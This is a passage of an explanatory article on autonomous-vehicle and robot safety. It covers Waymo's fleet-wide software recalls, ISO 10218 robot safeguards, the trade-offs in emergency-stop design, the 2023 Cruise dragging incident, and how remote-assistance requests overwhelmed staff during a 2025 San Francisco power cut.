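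California's ban may cause more injuries than it prevents if Waymo also crashes less than people do on freeways and its passengers switch to cars with human drivers. But without the ban, construction workers would still face extra risk, and they did not choose to ride in a driverless car. A fair comparison would need crash rates for Waymo and human drivers on the same freeways, and the rate at which human drivers enter closed lanes.

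### How one fault reaches a whole fleet

Waymo's cars share software, so a faulty update can affect all of them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the clearest case. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. Waymo's cars also had a feature that made them move if they were in the way of a bus. The two rules didn't conflict until an August 2025 update changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus, but their software then classified them as blocking it, and they drove past while its stop sign was still out.

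The bus feature already existed and became dangerous only when something else changed, like the old code that ruined Knight Capital. Testing the feature alone would therefore not have exposed the fault. Waymo installed the update on most of its cars in mid-September, recorded the first known violation on 22 September and began installing a fix on 5 November.

A fault like this can be common across a fleet but rarely seen in any one car. Suppose each of 4,000 cars meets a stopped school bus once a week and drives past it 1% of the time. The fleet will average 40 violations a week, but an inspector who follows a single car will wait an average of about two years to see one.

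In the United States, companies must file safety recalls for such faults, even when they can fix the software remotely. Waymo's recent recalls covered most or all of its fleet.

| Recall | Cars | What the cars did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded, faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
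| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving while it develops a fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Sometimes failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update |

Shared software also lets a company respond to a failure across its whole fleet faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove into it at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo restricted its entire fleet the same day to keep cars from driving where and when such floods were likely.

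Keeping cars out of a situation is easier than teaching them to handle it, however, and a software fix can fail. NHTSA is investigating whether the school bus update worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A fleet of warehouse robots with one shared planner would have the same weakness. Its owner could limit the damage by updating a few robots first, but a one-week trial of ten robots would probably miss a mistake that each robot makes once in two years.

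### Safety standards and emergency stops

Robot safety standards are meant to limit harm even when the planner makes a bad decision. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, had a major revision in 2025 and covers several ways to do this. A factory can put a fence around the robot, install a light beam that stops it when someone steps through, or make it slow down as people approach. It can also limit the robot's force so that contact is unlikely to injure anyone, with lower limits for the face than for the hand.

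Force limits and safety fences restrict the harm a robot can do, much as a spending limit restricts a purchasing agent, but they still depend on how the owner uses the robot. An arm that pushes too gently to bruise anyone can cause a serious injury if it is holding a knife, and a fence doesn't protect people if workers prop the gate open to save time.

An emergency stop is the last protection, and engineers have to choose how it stops the machine. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately, braking first and then cutting the power, and stopping with the power still on. Cutting the power is usually safe for a conveyor belt, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance. Without it, a 70-kilogram robot can fall onto the person who pressed the button. A robot arm may drop its load if it loses power, or keep someone's hand trapped if it freezes in place. Standards writers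 have been working on separate rules, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance.

For cars, the safest response depends on where they are. Stopping in a freeway lane may cause a crash, so a driverless car that detects a problem will normally try to pull over. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It should have stayed there, but it had not detected that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

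Stopping can also cause trouble when many cars do it at once. A power cut in December 2025 turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said its cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but some waited for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams. Asking a human is a sensible precaution for a single car, but a company that relies on it needs enough staff to handle requests from its whole fleet at once.
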